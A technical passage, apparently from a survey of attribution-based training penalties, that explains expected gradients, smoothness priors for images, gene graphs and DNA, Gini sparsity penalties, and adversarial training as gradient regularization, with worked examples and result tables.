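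FRESH did best on four of the five datasets and was nearly level on the fifth. Its results also varied less with the random seed. On the sentiment data, coin-flip masks gave scores between 0.47 and 0.84, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Part of the gap may come from how the methods were compared. Both jointly trained methods tended to select either the whole text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues cut the methods' rationales to the fixed length before classification, and an encoder trained on longer selections would do badly on the shortened ones. They also did not tune the settings for HardKuma, which had performed much better in its inventors' experiments.

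Requiring unbroken spans barely reduced FRESH's performance. With attention scores, spans and scattered words differed by at most 0.03 on every dataset. The difference was larger for readers. On MultiRC, annotators rated the spans 3.68 out of 5 for readability and the scattered words 2.50.

FRESH's guarantee covers only the final classifier, which receives only the rationale. Jain and colleagues concede that their method does not explain why the selector chose a particular passage. The selector still depends on a model that processed the full text. If that model gave high scores to different uninformative words in different classes, the final classifier could learn the pattern, even though training never rewarded the selector for producing it.

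## Smoothness penalties on expected gradients

A penalty can act directly on the mask produced by a model that selects a rationale, but an ordinary network has no such mask, so a smoothness penalty has to act on attributions computed from gradients at every training step. Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients to make this computationally practical. Their paper, a preprint in 2019 and a journal article in 2021, used the method to encourage smoothness over pixels, smoothness over related genes, and sparsity, with the sparsity penalty based on the Gini coefficient.

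### From one baseline to an average over the training data

Integrated gradients compare the input x with a single baseline x′, and somebody has to choose that baseline. Expected gradients average over the training data instead. If p(x′) is the density of the training data,

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · [ ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα ] · p(x′) dx′

The inner integral is the average gradient along the line from x′ to x, which is the expected gradient when α is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outer integral is an average over training examples. One expectation therefore covers both:

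EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

To estimate expected gradients, the software draws a training example x′ and a value of α, computes the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′), and multiplies the i-th entry by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The average of these products over many draws approaches the exact value.

The earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat beyond x = 1. If the training data consist of the values 0 and 1 in equal numbers and the input is 2, integrated gradients give 1 for the baseline 0 and 0 for the baseline 1, so the expected gradient is 0.5. A single draw gives 2 in a quarter of cases (x′ = 0 and α below 0.5) and 0 otherwise, which also averages to 0.5. Completeness holds in a new form, in which the attributions sum to the output for the input minus the average output over the training data, here 1 − 0.5.

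A single draw gives 2 or 0, which breaks completeness. Erion and colleagues still used one draw per image at each training step in their image experiments, arguing that the errors average out over many steps, as errors in mini-batch gradients do. Each image uses another image from the same batch as its reference, so the software reads no extra data. This adds one gradient computation per step, far fewer than integrated gradients need.

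The errors do not cancel completely, because a smoothness penalty takes absolute values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal expected gradients, but their single-draw estimates differ by +1 or −1 at random. The penalty is 0 on the exact attributions but always 1 on single draws. Training with one draw therefore also discourages differences between gradients at individual points along the paths, which is stricter than the penalty as written.

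### Why saturated units make plain gradients a poor target

Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, both with the value 2, and the model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), which ignores the second pixel. The gradient map is (0, 0), with a total variation of 0. With references of 0 and 1 for x₁, the expected gradients are (0.5, 0), with a total variation of 0.5. A smoothness penalty on the gradient is therefore zero, and it stays zero under small changes to the parameters, so it contributes nothing to the parameter updates.

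When attributions satisfy completeness, the network can lower the penalty only by making them smoother or by bringing its output for an image closer to the average output.

Erion and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features that matter. One measure masks features in order from the least to the most positive attribution and records how high the model's output stays. Expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67, plain gradients 0.10 and random attributions 0.03. On the corresponding measure that ignores the attribution's sign, the scores were 0.906, 0.905, 0.838 and 0.593, in the same order. Plain gradients thus show fairly well which features matter, but give little information about whether a feature raised or lowered a given output. Averaging over many baselines added little to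 integrated gradients in this test, so the main advantage of expected gradients for training is that they need less computation.

### The pixel penalty and its prior

For images, the penalty is the total variation of the attributions, summed over the training images ℓ:

Ω_pixel = Σ_ℓ Σᵢⱼ ( |φᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φᵢ,ⱼ| + |φᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φᵢ,ⱼ| )

Erion and colleagues call such terms attribution priors, because a penalty can be interpreted as the negative logarithm of a prior probability. If the difference d between two neighbouring attributions has a Laplace distribution with mean zero, its density is proportional to exp(−λ|d|), and the negative logarithm is λ|d| plus a constant. Minimizing the total loss then means finding the most probable model, given the prior belief that most neighbouring attributions are nearly equal. This interpretation is loose because it treats the differences as independent, but the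 differences around any square of four pixels must sum to zero.

The shape of the prior affects which maps receive a low penalty. With an absolute-value penalty, a rise in attribution from 0 to 3 adds 3, whether it happens in one jump or in three steps of 1. A squared penalty would add 9 for the jump and 3 for the steps. The absolute value therefore allows a sharp edge, such as the outline of an object, as long as the map is flat on both sides.

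Erion and colleagues divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the total variation, so that the network could not lower the penalty by shrinking its attributions. For example, the maps (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25, and both score 4 after the division.

### Image experiments

Erion and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST and a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, each with five random initializations. They tried 20 values of the penalty weight λ and kept the one that gave the smoothest attributions among those that kept test accuracy within a set margin of natural training (10% in the main CIFAR-10 experiment). They added Gaussian noise to the test images to simulate a change in the data. At high noise levels, the network with the smoothness penalty was more than twice as accurate as the naturally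 trained one. The same penalty on plain gradients, with λ chosen by the same rule, did not produce this gain.

On images without noise, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85. Part of this loss is due to the selection rule, which allows any drop within the limit if the maps become smoother. With a limit of 1%, λ was ten times smaller and accuracy fell only to 0.925, but the gain under noise was modest, as it was for the penalty on plain gradients. The advantage of expected gradients over plain gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore appeared only at the setting that lowered accuracy by eight points. On MNIST, the two versions did about equally well.

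| Dataset and network | Setting | Natural training | Pixel penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Accuracy within 1% | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Accuracy within 1% | 0.930 | 0.925 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | Accuracy within 10% | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1 epoch of fine-tuning | 0.709 | 0.699 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 1.25 epochs of fine-tuning | 0.709 | 0.674 |

The ImageNet rows give top-1 accuracy for a pretrained network that Erion and colleagues fine-tuned with the penalty, doubling λ after the first epoch. Training penalized only expected gradients, but the fine-tuned network's maps also looked clearer with integrated gradients and plain gradients. This suggests that the penalty changed the network itself, and that the clearer maps were not just an artifact of one attribution method.

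A linear example shows why smoothness should help against this kind of noise. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the same value. A model that gives one of them weight 1 and a model that gives each of the four weight ¼ have the same output. If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel, the noise in the output has standard deviation σ for the first model and σ/2 for the second. Gaussian noise is thus close to the kind of disturbance that the penalty should help a network resist. The result is weaker evidence of robustness to changes that affect whole regions, such as a new background or different lighting.

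### The graph penalty for genes

Genes have no positions on a grid, but biologists have mapped which of them interact. Erion and colleagues used such a map as a graph, in which Wᵢⱼ is the strength or probability of the interaction between genes i and j. They first averaged the absolute attributions of each gene over all samples to get φ̄ᵢ, then penalized

Ω_graph = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀ L φ̄

where the sum counts each pair of connected genes once. L is the graph Laplacian, D − W, and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each gene's connections. Suppose gene 2 has a connection of weight 1 to gene 1 and one of weight 0.5 to gene 3, and the average attributions are (3, 1, 1). The penalty is 1 × (3 − 1)² + 0.5 × (1 − 1)² = 4. Raising all three attributions by the same amount would not change it.

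The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior because exp(−νφ̄ᵀLφ̄), where ν is the penalty's weight, has the form of a normal density in which connected genes tend to have similar values. Squaring the differences penalizes one large gap between related genes more than several small gaps with the same total. This suits the belief that importance changes gradually across a gene network, whereas in an image it can change abruptly at edges.

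Averaging absolute attributions also avoids a problem with signs. Two related genes can have opposite effects, for example if one activates a process that the other suppresses, and a penalty on signed values would push their effects towards each other. *Joint identification of spatially variable genes via a network-assisted Bayesian regularization approach* (2024) describes a statistical method with a Laplacian in its Gaussian prior. The method handles negatively correlated neighbours by multiplying the entries of the Laplacian by a matrix of expected signs. A penalty on absolute attributions doesn't require the signs to be specified, but it also cannot use them.

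### Leukaemia drugs and the randomized graph

The graph penalty was tested on a network that predicted how well a drug works against the cancer cells of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The inputs were the activity of a patient's genes and the identity of the drug, and the target was the drug concentration needed to kill half of the cells. The data covered 30,816 combinations of 218 patients and 145 drugs. No patient appeared in both the training and test sets, so the network had to generalize to new patients.

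Erion and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers normally, then trained it for five more epochs, alternating between the prediction loss and the graph penalty, with ten reference samples per input. They trained ten networks for each condition and compared how much of the variance in drug response each explained on the test set.

| Comparison | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Graph penalty against natural training | 3.59 | 0.002 |
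| Graph penalty against a graph convolutional network | 3.30 | 0.004 |
| Randomized graph against natural training | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| Five extra epochs without penalty against natural training | – | 0.76 |

A graph convolutional network builds the gene graph into its architecture, but memory limits restricted the one tested to a single graph layer. Applying the same graph penalty to plain gradients did not improve significantly on natural training.

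The most informative control is the randomized graph, which had as many connections as the real one but in random places. It did no better than no penalty, which suggests that the real graph helped because it contained true information about genes, and that smoothing attributions over an arbitrary graph does not help in general. However, the test compared the randomized graph with training without a penalty, so it does not establish that the real graph was significantly better than the randomized one. Random placement also evens out the number of connections per gene, while real gene networks have hubs with many partners. The gain could therefore come from identifying the hubs, even if the individual connections are wrong. A control that shuffles connections but preserves each gene's number of partners would separate these explanations. The ten networks also shared one split of the patients,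 so the p-values reflect variation between training runs but not between groups of patients.

Erion and colleagues also checked whether the most important genes belonged to known biological pathways. They found 155 significant pathways with the graph penalty, several of them related to the disease, and two without it. This is weaker evidence than the gain in prediction. They point out that a network trained without the penalty may rely on one gene from each group of correlated genes. The penalty spreads importance across the group, which raises the pathway count even if predictions stay the same.

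*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the belief behind the penalty. It analysed breast-cancer data on a network of interacting proteins and found that attributions peaked among the direct neighbours of disease-related hubs and declined with distance. However, graph neural networks mix information between neighbours by design, so some of this smoothness would appear regardless of the biology.

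### Computing cost

With one reference per input, a penalty on expected gradients is not much more demanding to compute than a penalty on plain gradients. Erion and colleagues found that the two used nearly the same time and memory when they trained a VGG16 network on images of skin lesions. The time and memory required depend on how many references the penalty needs, and Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) argued in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that one is too few.

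On AlexNet, they masked the pixels with the lowest attributions first and measured how well the correct class kept its score. Integrated gradients with 128 steps reached 7.57, expected gradients with one reference 4.92, random attributions 3.68 and plain gradients 3.62. They then trained small networks with the Gini penalty to predict ten-year survival from medical data, and predictions improved as the number of references rose. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match Hesse and colleagues' own method, and did slightly better with more.

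That method computes integrated gradients from a single gradient, at the price of a restriction on the network. The network must satisfy F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0, so that halving all inputs halves the output. The gradient is then the same at every point on the line from zero to x, and the integral disappears:

IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

This property holds if the activation functions bend only at zero, as ReLU does, the pooling layers take averages or select values such as the maximum, and no layer has a bias term (a constant added to its output). The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) violates the last condition, because bending at 1 requires biases. Without biases, the output cannot level off between zero and the input, so this kind of saturation does not occur.

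Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for a ResNet-50. The restriction excludes sigmoid activations and the softmax attention of standard transformers. It also fixes the baseline at zero, so an input feature with value zero never gets any credit, the problem that averaging over baselines was meant to solve.

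| ResNet-50, two images per step | Time per step | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients, 32 references | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |
| Hesse and colleagues' method | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |

The time differs by a factor of 130. The number of references accounts for a factor of about 32, so the rest presumably comes from the implementation or the hardware. The need for 32 references comes from a sparsity penalty on 118 medical features, so it doesn't establish how many references a smoothness penalty on images needs. Erion and colleagues got their image results with one reference. The computation needed to differentiate gradients remains an obstacle to training large models with any such penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls the overhead of a related group of methods, which approximate second derivatives, "prohibitive" at scale.

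### A Fourier penalty for DNA

Total variation suits attribution maps with a few large regions, but it works less well for networks that predict where proteins bind to DNA. Proteins that switch genes on and off bind at motifs, which are short patterns of about 6 to 20 bases (DNA letters), so a good map should have several narrow peaks. Total variation counts both edges of every peak, so one peak of height 1 adds 2 to the penalty and two separate peaks add 4. The network can therefore lower the penalty by ignoring a motif.

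Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, penalized only variation that is too rapid to be a motif. A Fourier transform decomposes the attributions along a DNA sequence into waves of different frequencies. If m̂ᵢ is the share of the total magnitude in the wave that completes i cycles over the sequence, the penalty is

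L_p = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ m̂ᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 for i ≤ T and wᵢ = 1/(1 + (i − T)^0.2) for i > T

The threshold T corresponds to the shortest plausible motif, 6 or 7 bases. A wave with a period of 7 bases completes about 143 cycles in a sequence of 1,000 bases. Slower waves have weight 1 and are not penalized. The weight drops to 0.5 just above the threshold and to about 0.28 at 100 cycles above it. Shrinking all attributions does not lower the penalty, because the shares sum to 1. The magnitudes also do not depend on where in the sequence a motif lies.

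Tseng and colleagues applied the penalty to plain gradients, because they take little compute, but evaluated the trained networks with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method. They used four datasets on protein binding and DNA accessibility. For networks that make yes-or-no predictions, the best accuracy over 30 initializations rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The attributions also became more similar across networks trained from different random starts. For SPI1, a protein that binds DNA in blood cells, this similarity rose from 95.6 to 134.3 on a scale that combines sequence and attribution. It does not measure how stable one network's attributions are when its input changes.

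The strongest evidence comes from artificial sequences into which Tseng and colleagues had inserted the motifs, so they knew where the motifs were. The share of attribution on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%. On real data, they compared the attributions with the regions where laboratory measurements showed binding, and the gains were smaller. The table gives the results for SPI1, where overlap is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding those regions from the attributions.

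| Penalty | Predictive performance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.595 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | Better than with the Fourier penalty | 0.585 |
| Total variation, weight not tuned | Worse than with no penalty | 0.616 |
| Total variation, weight tuned | Validation loss 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Fourier | Validation loss 0.262 | 0.616 |

Total variation could match the Fourier penalty's overlap or come close to its predictive performance, but not both at once. As with the gene graph, the result depended on whether the penalty described the data correctly. The L2 penalty, an ordinary way to prevent overfitting, gave the best predictions and the worst overlap, so a network can predict better while its attributions agree less with the known biology.

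In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), reviewers raised objections that the final version only partly addresses. One reviewer wanted a network trained with both the Fourier penalty and ordinary regularization, which practitioners would probably use, but Tseng and colleagues left that combination to future work. Another pointed out that the penalty applies only to sequences with known binding, so it requires yes-or-no labels for binding regions. The reviewers also noted that a Fourier transform treats the two ends of a sequence as neighbours, which can distort the penalty when both ends have high attributions. They added that the threshold could suppress real motifs shorter than seven bases.

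### Smoothness terms in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep a smoothness term but apply it to a separate explainer. *P-TAME* (2025) trains an attention mechanism to produce explanation maps for an image classifier and penalizes squared differences between neighbouring values in those maps. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) adds total variation to the loss for a mask that marks the pixels behind a prediction. These terms cannot make the classifier less sensitive to noise, because they do not change it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) traces irregular attributions to training objectives that do not constrain input gradients, but it reweights gradients along the integration path of an already trained model.

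Other recent work trains the model itself but supplies target attributions. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses the term "attribution prior" for external word scores that the model's integrated gradients have to match, and *Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalizes disagreement with human guidance about each example. *Position* (2026) describes attribution methods applied after training as the most prevalent way to interpret models in genomics, where both the graph penalty and the Fourier penalty had their best results.

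## Sparsity penalties on attributions

A sparsity penalty concentrates importance on a few features instead of spreading it over related ones, as a smoothness penalty does. A model with few inputs saves the cost of measurements and is less likely to overfit when there are few patients to learn from. The usual way to get such a model is to add an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the loss. In linear regression, where each feature has one weight, this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, but it is less reliable in a deep network.

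### What an L1 penalty rewards

An L1 penalty falls whenever the values shrink, whether or not they become more concentrated. Erion and colleagues compare a model that puts weight w on one feature with a model that puts w/(2p) on each of p features. The penalty is w for the first model and w/2 for the second, so it favours the model that uses every feature. In a network with ReLU units, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the second layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but cuts an L1 penalty on the first layer to a tenth. A penalty on all layers discourages this rescaling because it also includes the second layer's larger weights.

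Input gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the layers does not change them. But a feature with a small gradient can still matter. Suppose the predicted risk of death jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a certain blood pressure, and no patient in the training set is close to that threshold. The gradient with respect to blood pressure is zero for every patient, and so is the penalty, even though blood pressure determines the prediction. Expected gradients assign blood pressure a nonzero attribution, because some of the paths between patients cross the threshold.

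An L1 penalty on expected gradients attributions does not directly reward concentrating them on a few features. By completeness, a patient's attributions sum to the model's output for that patient minus its average output, so their absolute values sum to at least the size of this difference. Any attributions that all have the same sign reach this minimum, whether one feature has the whole amount or all features share it equally. The penalty therefore discourages attributions that cancel each other out and predictions far from the average.

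### The Gini penalty

Erion and colleagues instead penalized a low Gini coefficient. They averaged the absolute expected gradients of each feature over the patients to get φ̄ᵢ, then added to the loss a multiple of

Ω_sparse = −Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ) = −2G(φ̄)

where p is the number of features. The paper prints n, its symbol for the number of samples, in place of p, but the stated equality with −2G holds only for the number of features. Using the number of samples would multiply the penalty by a constant, which a different penalty weight could offset.

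The numerator is similar to a total variation, but it covers all pairs of features and the minus sign rewards differences instead of penalizing them. The denominator makes the penalty independent of scale:

| Average attributions | Sum (L1) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| (0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the largest value differs from each of the others by 0.6. These differences sum to 3.6 when each pair is counted in both orders, and dividing by 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 gives 0.45. The third row is just the second row halved, but its L1 penalty is lower than that of the first row, the only one that relies on a single feature.

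### Predicting ten-year survival from 100 patients

Erion and colleagues tested the penalty on data from NHANES I, an American health survey from the early 1970s. The data cover 13,000 patients and 35 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory measurements. Giving each value of a categorical variable its own column turned the 35 variables into 118 features. The task was to predict whether a patient was still alive ten years later.

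To simulate a shortage of data, they drew 100 patients for training and 100 for validation, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random draws. The network had hidden layers of 512, 128 and 32 units. For each penalty, they tried 121 weights between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁵ and kept the one with the highest area under the ROC curve (AUC) on the validation set. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died.

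The sparse group lasso, one of the alternative penalties, combines an L1 penalty with a penalty on the Euclidean length of each feature's group of weights, which encourages all the weights of a feature to shrink together. The table gives paired t statistics over the 200 draws. Positive values mean that the Gini penalty on expected gradients performed better.

| Compared with | t for AUC | t for sparsity |
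|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Sparse group lasso on all layers | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini on plain gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L1 on plain gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Gini and L1 together on expected gradients | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The Gini penalty lost its advantage in AUC when Erion and colleagues replaced either the Gini coefficient with L1 or expected gradients with plain gradients, so both parts contributed. Adding an L1 term to the Gini penalty made no significant difference.

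The t statistics measure how consistent the gains were, not how large. With 200 draws, a value of 4.3 means that the average gain over L1 on all weights was about 0.3 standard deviations of the difference between paired runs. The L1 penalty on weights was therefore a strong competitor, despite its theoretical faults. The sparsity column is weaker evidence than the AUC column, because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the same Gini coefficient that their method optimizes. The penalty does not directly optimize prediction, but the gains in prediction come from one dataset and one training set size.

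This sparsity is global: it applies to attributions averaged over the dataset and does not necessarily make each explanation short. A model that uses the same 20 of the 118 features equally for every patient has a global Gini coefficient of 1 − 20/118 = 0.83, but each explanation still lists 20 features. Erion and colleagues contrast their goal with the "neural lasso", an earlier L1 penalty on gradients by Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez that aims for a short explanation of each prediction. Global sparsity also does not correspond directly to fewer measurements, because a categorical variable with five values counts as five features.

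### L1 penalties on Shapley values

The networks of Wang and colleagues, whose layers compute Shapley values, allow an L1 penalty on the explanation of each prediction. With two features, the Shapley value of the first is the average of two changes in the output when that feature moves from a reference value to its actual value, one with the second feature at its reference value and one with the second at its actual value. The number of combinations of reference and actual values doubles with each added feature, so each module in the network usually handles only two to four features. The network adds up many modules to cover the whole input.

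The effect of the penalty depended on the data. On the breast-cancer data, it raised the sparsity score about fourfold. On Yeast, which has eight features, the score rose only from 0.00275 to 0.00425, while accuracy went from 0.587 to 0.592. The breast-cancer results also suggest that the penalty shrank the attributions. Wang and colleagues list the coefficient of variation under the L1 penalty as undefined, presumably because some explanations were all zeros, which makes the mean in the denominator zero.

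Sparsity can reduce computation in these networks because once a feature's Shapley values reach zero in one layer, they stay at zero in all later layers. The software can then skip the computations that involve only such features. When Wang and colleagues removed the smallest values on MNIST, accuracy held up best in networks trained with the L1 penalty, especially when the penalty applied to every layer.

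### Adversarial training as an L1 penalty

Adversarial training can also make attributions sparse, because it acts much like a gradient penalty when the alterations are small. In the linear approximation, an alteration δ raises the loss by δᵀ∇ₓL, which is largest when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of δᵀ∇ₓL = ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ| = ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

For the gradient (3, −1, 0, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst alteration adds 0.1 to the first and fourth pixels and subtracts 0.1 from the second. It raises the loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45, which is 0.1 times the gradient's L1 norm, 4.5. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus an L1 penalty on the loss gradient of each example.

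This penalty also rewards shrinking every value, but it can still make a map sparser because it pushes large and small values down by the same amount. Suppose training could reduce each absolute gradient in (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) separately. Subtracting 0.05 from each gives (0.65, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.45 to 0.56. Subtracting another 0.05 leaves only the first value above zero and raises the coefficient to 0.75. A squared penalty pushes each value down in proportion to its size, so it would shrink all four by the same percentage and leave the coefficient at 0.45.

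Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed one-layer models, such as logistic regression, where the link to the L1 norm is exact. With labels y = ±1 and an ordinary loss of ℓ(−y·wᵀx), the loss under the worst alteration is ℓ(ε‖w‖₁ − y·wᵀx). The norm of the weights is inside the loss function, whereas ordinary L1 regularization adds it to the loss. The norm therefore has little effect on examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, where the loss is nearly flat.

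They then calculated how one training step changes a weight on average. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i, defined as half the difference between its averages in the two classes. If the feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the correct sign, the weight's absolute value grows on average by at most c(|aᵢ| − ε), where c is the average slope of the loss. With ε = 0.1, the weight of a feature with strength 0.04 shrinks, while a feature with strength 0.3 can keep a substantial weight. The effect is strongest early in training, when errors are common and c is large. This result applies to single steps, not the final model. In a one-layer model, small weights also lead to small attributions, because each feature's integrated gradient is proportional to (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ.

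Discarding weak features can reduce accuracy because they may be informative together. For example, if 100 independent features each have strength 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2, one alone classifies about 58% of cases correctly, but their sum classifies about 98%. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.1 can reverse the signal in all of them, so adversarial training removes them. The model then loses their combined evidence on unaltered data as well.

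### Sparser maps on five datasets

Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the weights. They computed the Gini coefficient of the integrated gradients for each input, averaged it over the test set and subtracted the average for natural training. This measures individual explanations, unlike the global measure in the mortality experiment. They used convolutional networks for the three image datasets and logistic regression for Mushroom and Spambase, which are tabular.

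| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial | Accuracy lost (%) | Gini gain, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The L1 penalty nearly matched adversarial training for logistic regression but did much worse on images, probably because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position, so setting some of the filter's weights to zero doesn't disconnect any pixel from the output. The table compares the methods at single settings that differ in accuracy, but Chalasani and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods on four of the datasets, and adversarial training gave sparser attributions at comparable accuracy on all four. The gains on images are modest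 on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because some natural maps are already sparse. Most of an MNIST image is black, for example, and black pixels get little or no attribution.

The result also held with DeepSHAP in place of integrated gradients. With DeepSHAP, adversarial training raised the coefficient by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, while the L1 penalty raised it by less than 0.01 on both.

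### Choosing the norm

Adversarial training penalizes a norm of the gradient, and the limit on the alteration determines which norm. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used this relation, known as duality, to design training for particular kinds of map. They chose the norm to penalize, then derived the matching limit or penalty on the alteration.

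| Penalty on the gradient | Matching rule for the alteration |
|---|---|
| L1 norm | No pixel changes by more than ε |
| Group norm: sum of the Euclidean lengths of the patches | No patch changes by more than ε in Euclidean length |
| Elastic net: ε₁ times the L1 norm plus ε₂ times the squared length | Changes up to ε₁ per pixel are free; larger ones have a quadratic cost |

The group norm encourages whole patches to have zero gradient. Suppose an image has two patches of two pixels each. The gradients (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 4, 0) both have an L1 norm of 7, but their group norms are 5 and 7, so the group norm favours the map confined to one patch. The squared term in the elastic net is meant to make the sparse pattern more stable.

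Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They also measured DiffROAR, which compares networks retrained on images without the highest-ranked pixels with networks retrained on images without the lowest-ranked ones. A higher score means the ranking better separates useful pixels from useless ones.

| Training | Gini (%) | Accuracy (%) | DiffROAR (%) |
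|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 46.5 | 89.0 | 1.81 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 90.5 | 2.95 |
| L1 norm, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 78.9 | 1.97 |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 50.1 | 86.8 | 2.57 |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 83.8 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4 | 87.7 | 3.24 |

A small ε made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy. Raising it to 0.10 added another nine points of sparsity but lowered accuracy by more than eleven points and DiffROAR by about one, so the sparsest maps were not the most informative. The Gini coefficient ignores position, so it cannot show whether the group norm produced more connected maps.

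Results on artificial images with known class features were similarly mixed. When only the features that distinguish the classes counted as correct, L1 training raised the maps' precision from 16% to 31% and their recall from 44% to 65%. But the images also had regions that revealed only where the object was. When Gong and colleagues scored these as a separate, less important category, recall fell from 9.9% to 6.4%, because the sparser maps left such regions out.

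In another test, Gong and colleagues used the elastic net version to train a network on randomly permuted labels. The network gave the same prediction for every image, and its saliency maps were zero everywhere. They count this in the method's favour because the maps changed when the labels no longer had any relation to the images. It is also the extreme case of shrinkage, in which a model reduces the penalty to zero because its output doesn't depend on its input.

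They also added the norms directly to the standard training loss, as a property penalty. The resulting maps lacked the structure that adversarial training produced, which they attributed to such a loss being hard to optimize. The evidence is a few example maps, but it agrees with the mortality experiment, where the L1 penalty on plain gradients also gave poor results.

The two approaches may also impose different requirements on the network, because they are equivalent only for small alterations. Gong and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation by λr²/2, where r is the Euclidean length of the alteration and λ limits how fast the gradient can change. Their images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing each by only 0.01 gives a length of 3.9, for which the bound permits a large error. A network can satisfy a direct gradient penalty by being flat only at the training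 images, whereas adversarial training also requires a low loss some distance away from them.

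## Sparsity penalties guided by the model's predictions

The Gini penalty and adversarial training treat correctly and incorrectly classified examples alike. But a compact, clear map can make a mistake look well founded, which is a reason to treat right and wrong predictions differently. Halliwell and Lecue (2020) built this distinction into the loss in *Trustworthy Convolutional Neural Networks*.

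### A loss that links map size to prediction error

At each training step, Halliwell and Lecue compute a saliency map for every image, for example with Grad-CAM, and average its values into one number, S. Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, so S is the map's L1 norm divided by the number of cells. With C for the image's cross-entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss for one image is

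λC + (1 − λ)S + C(1 − S) + S(1 − C)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances prediction error against map size in the first two terms. The last two terms make the penalty on the map depend on the prediction:

| Prediction | C | S | C(1 − S) | S(1 − C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
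| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

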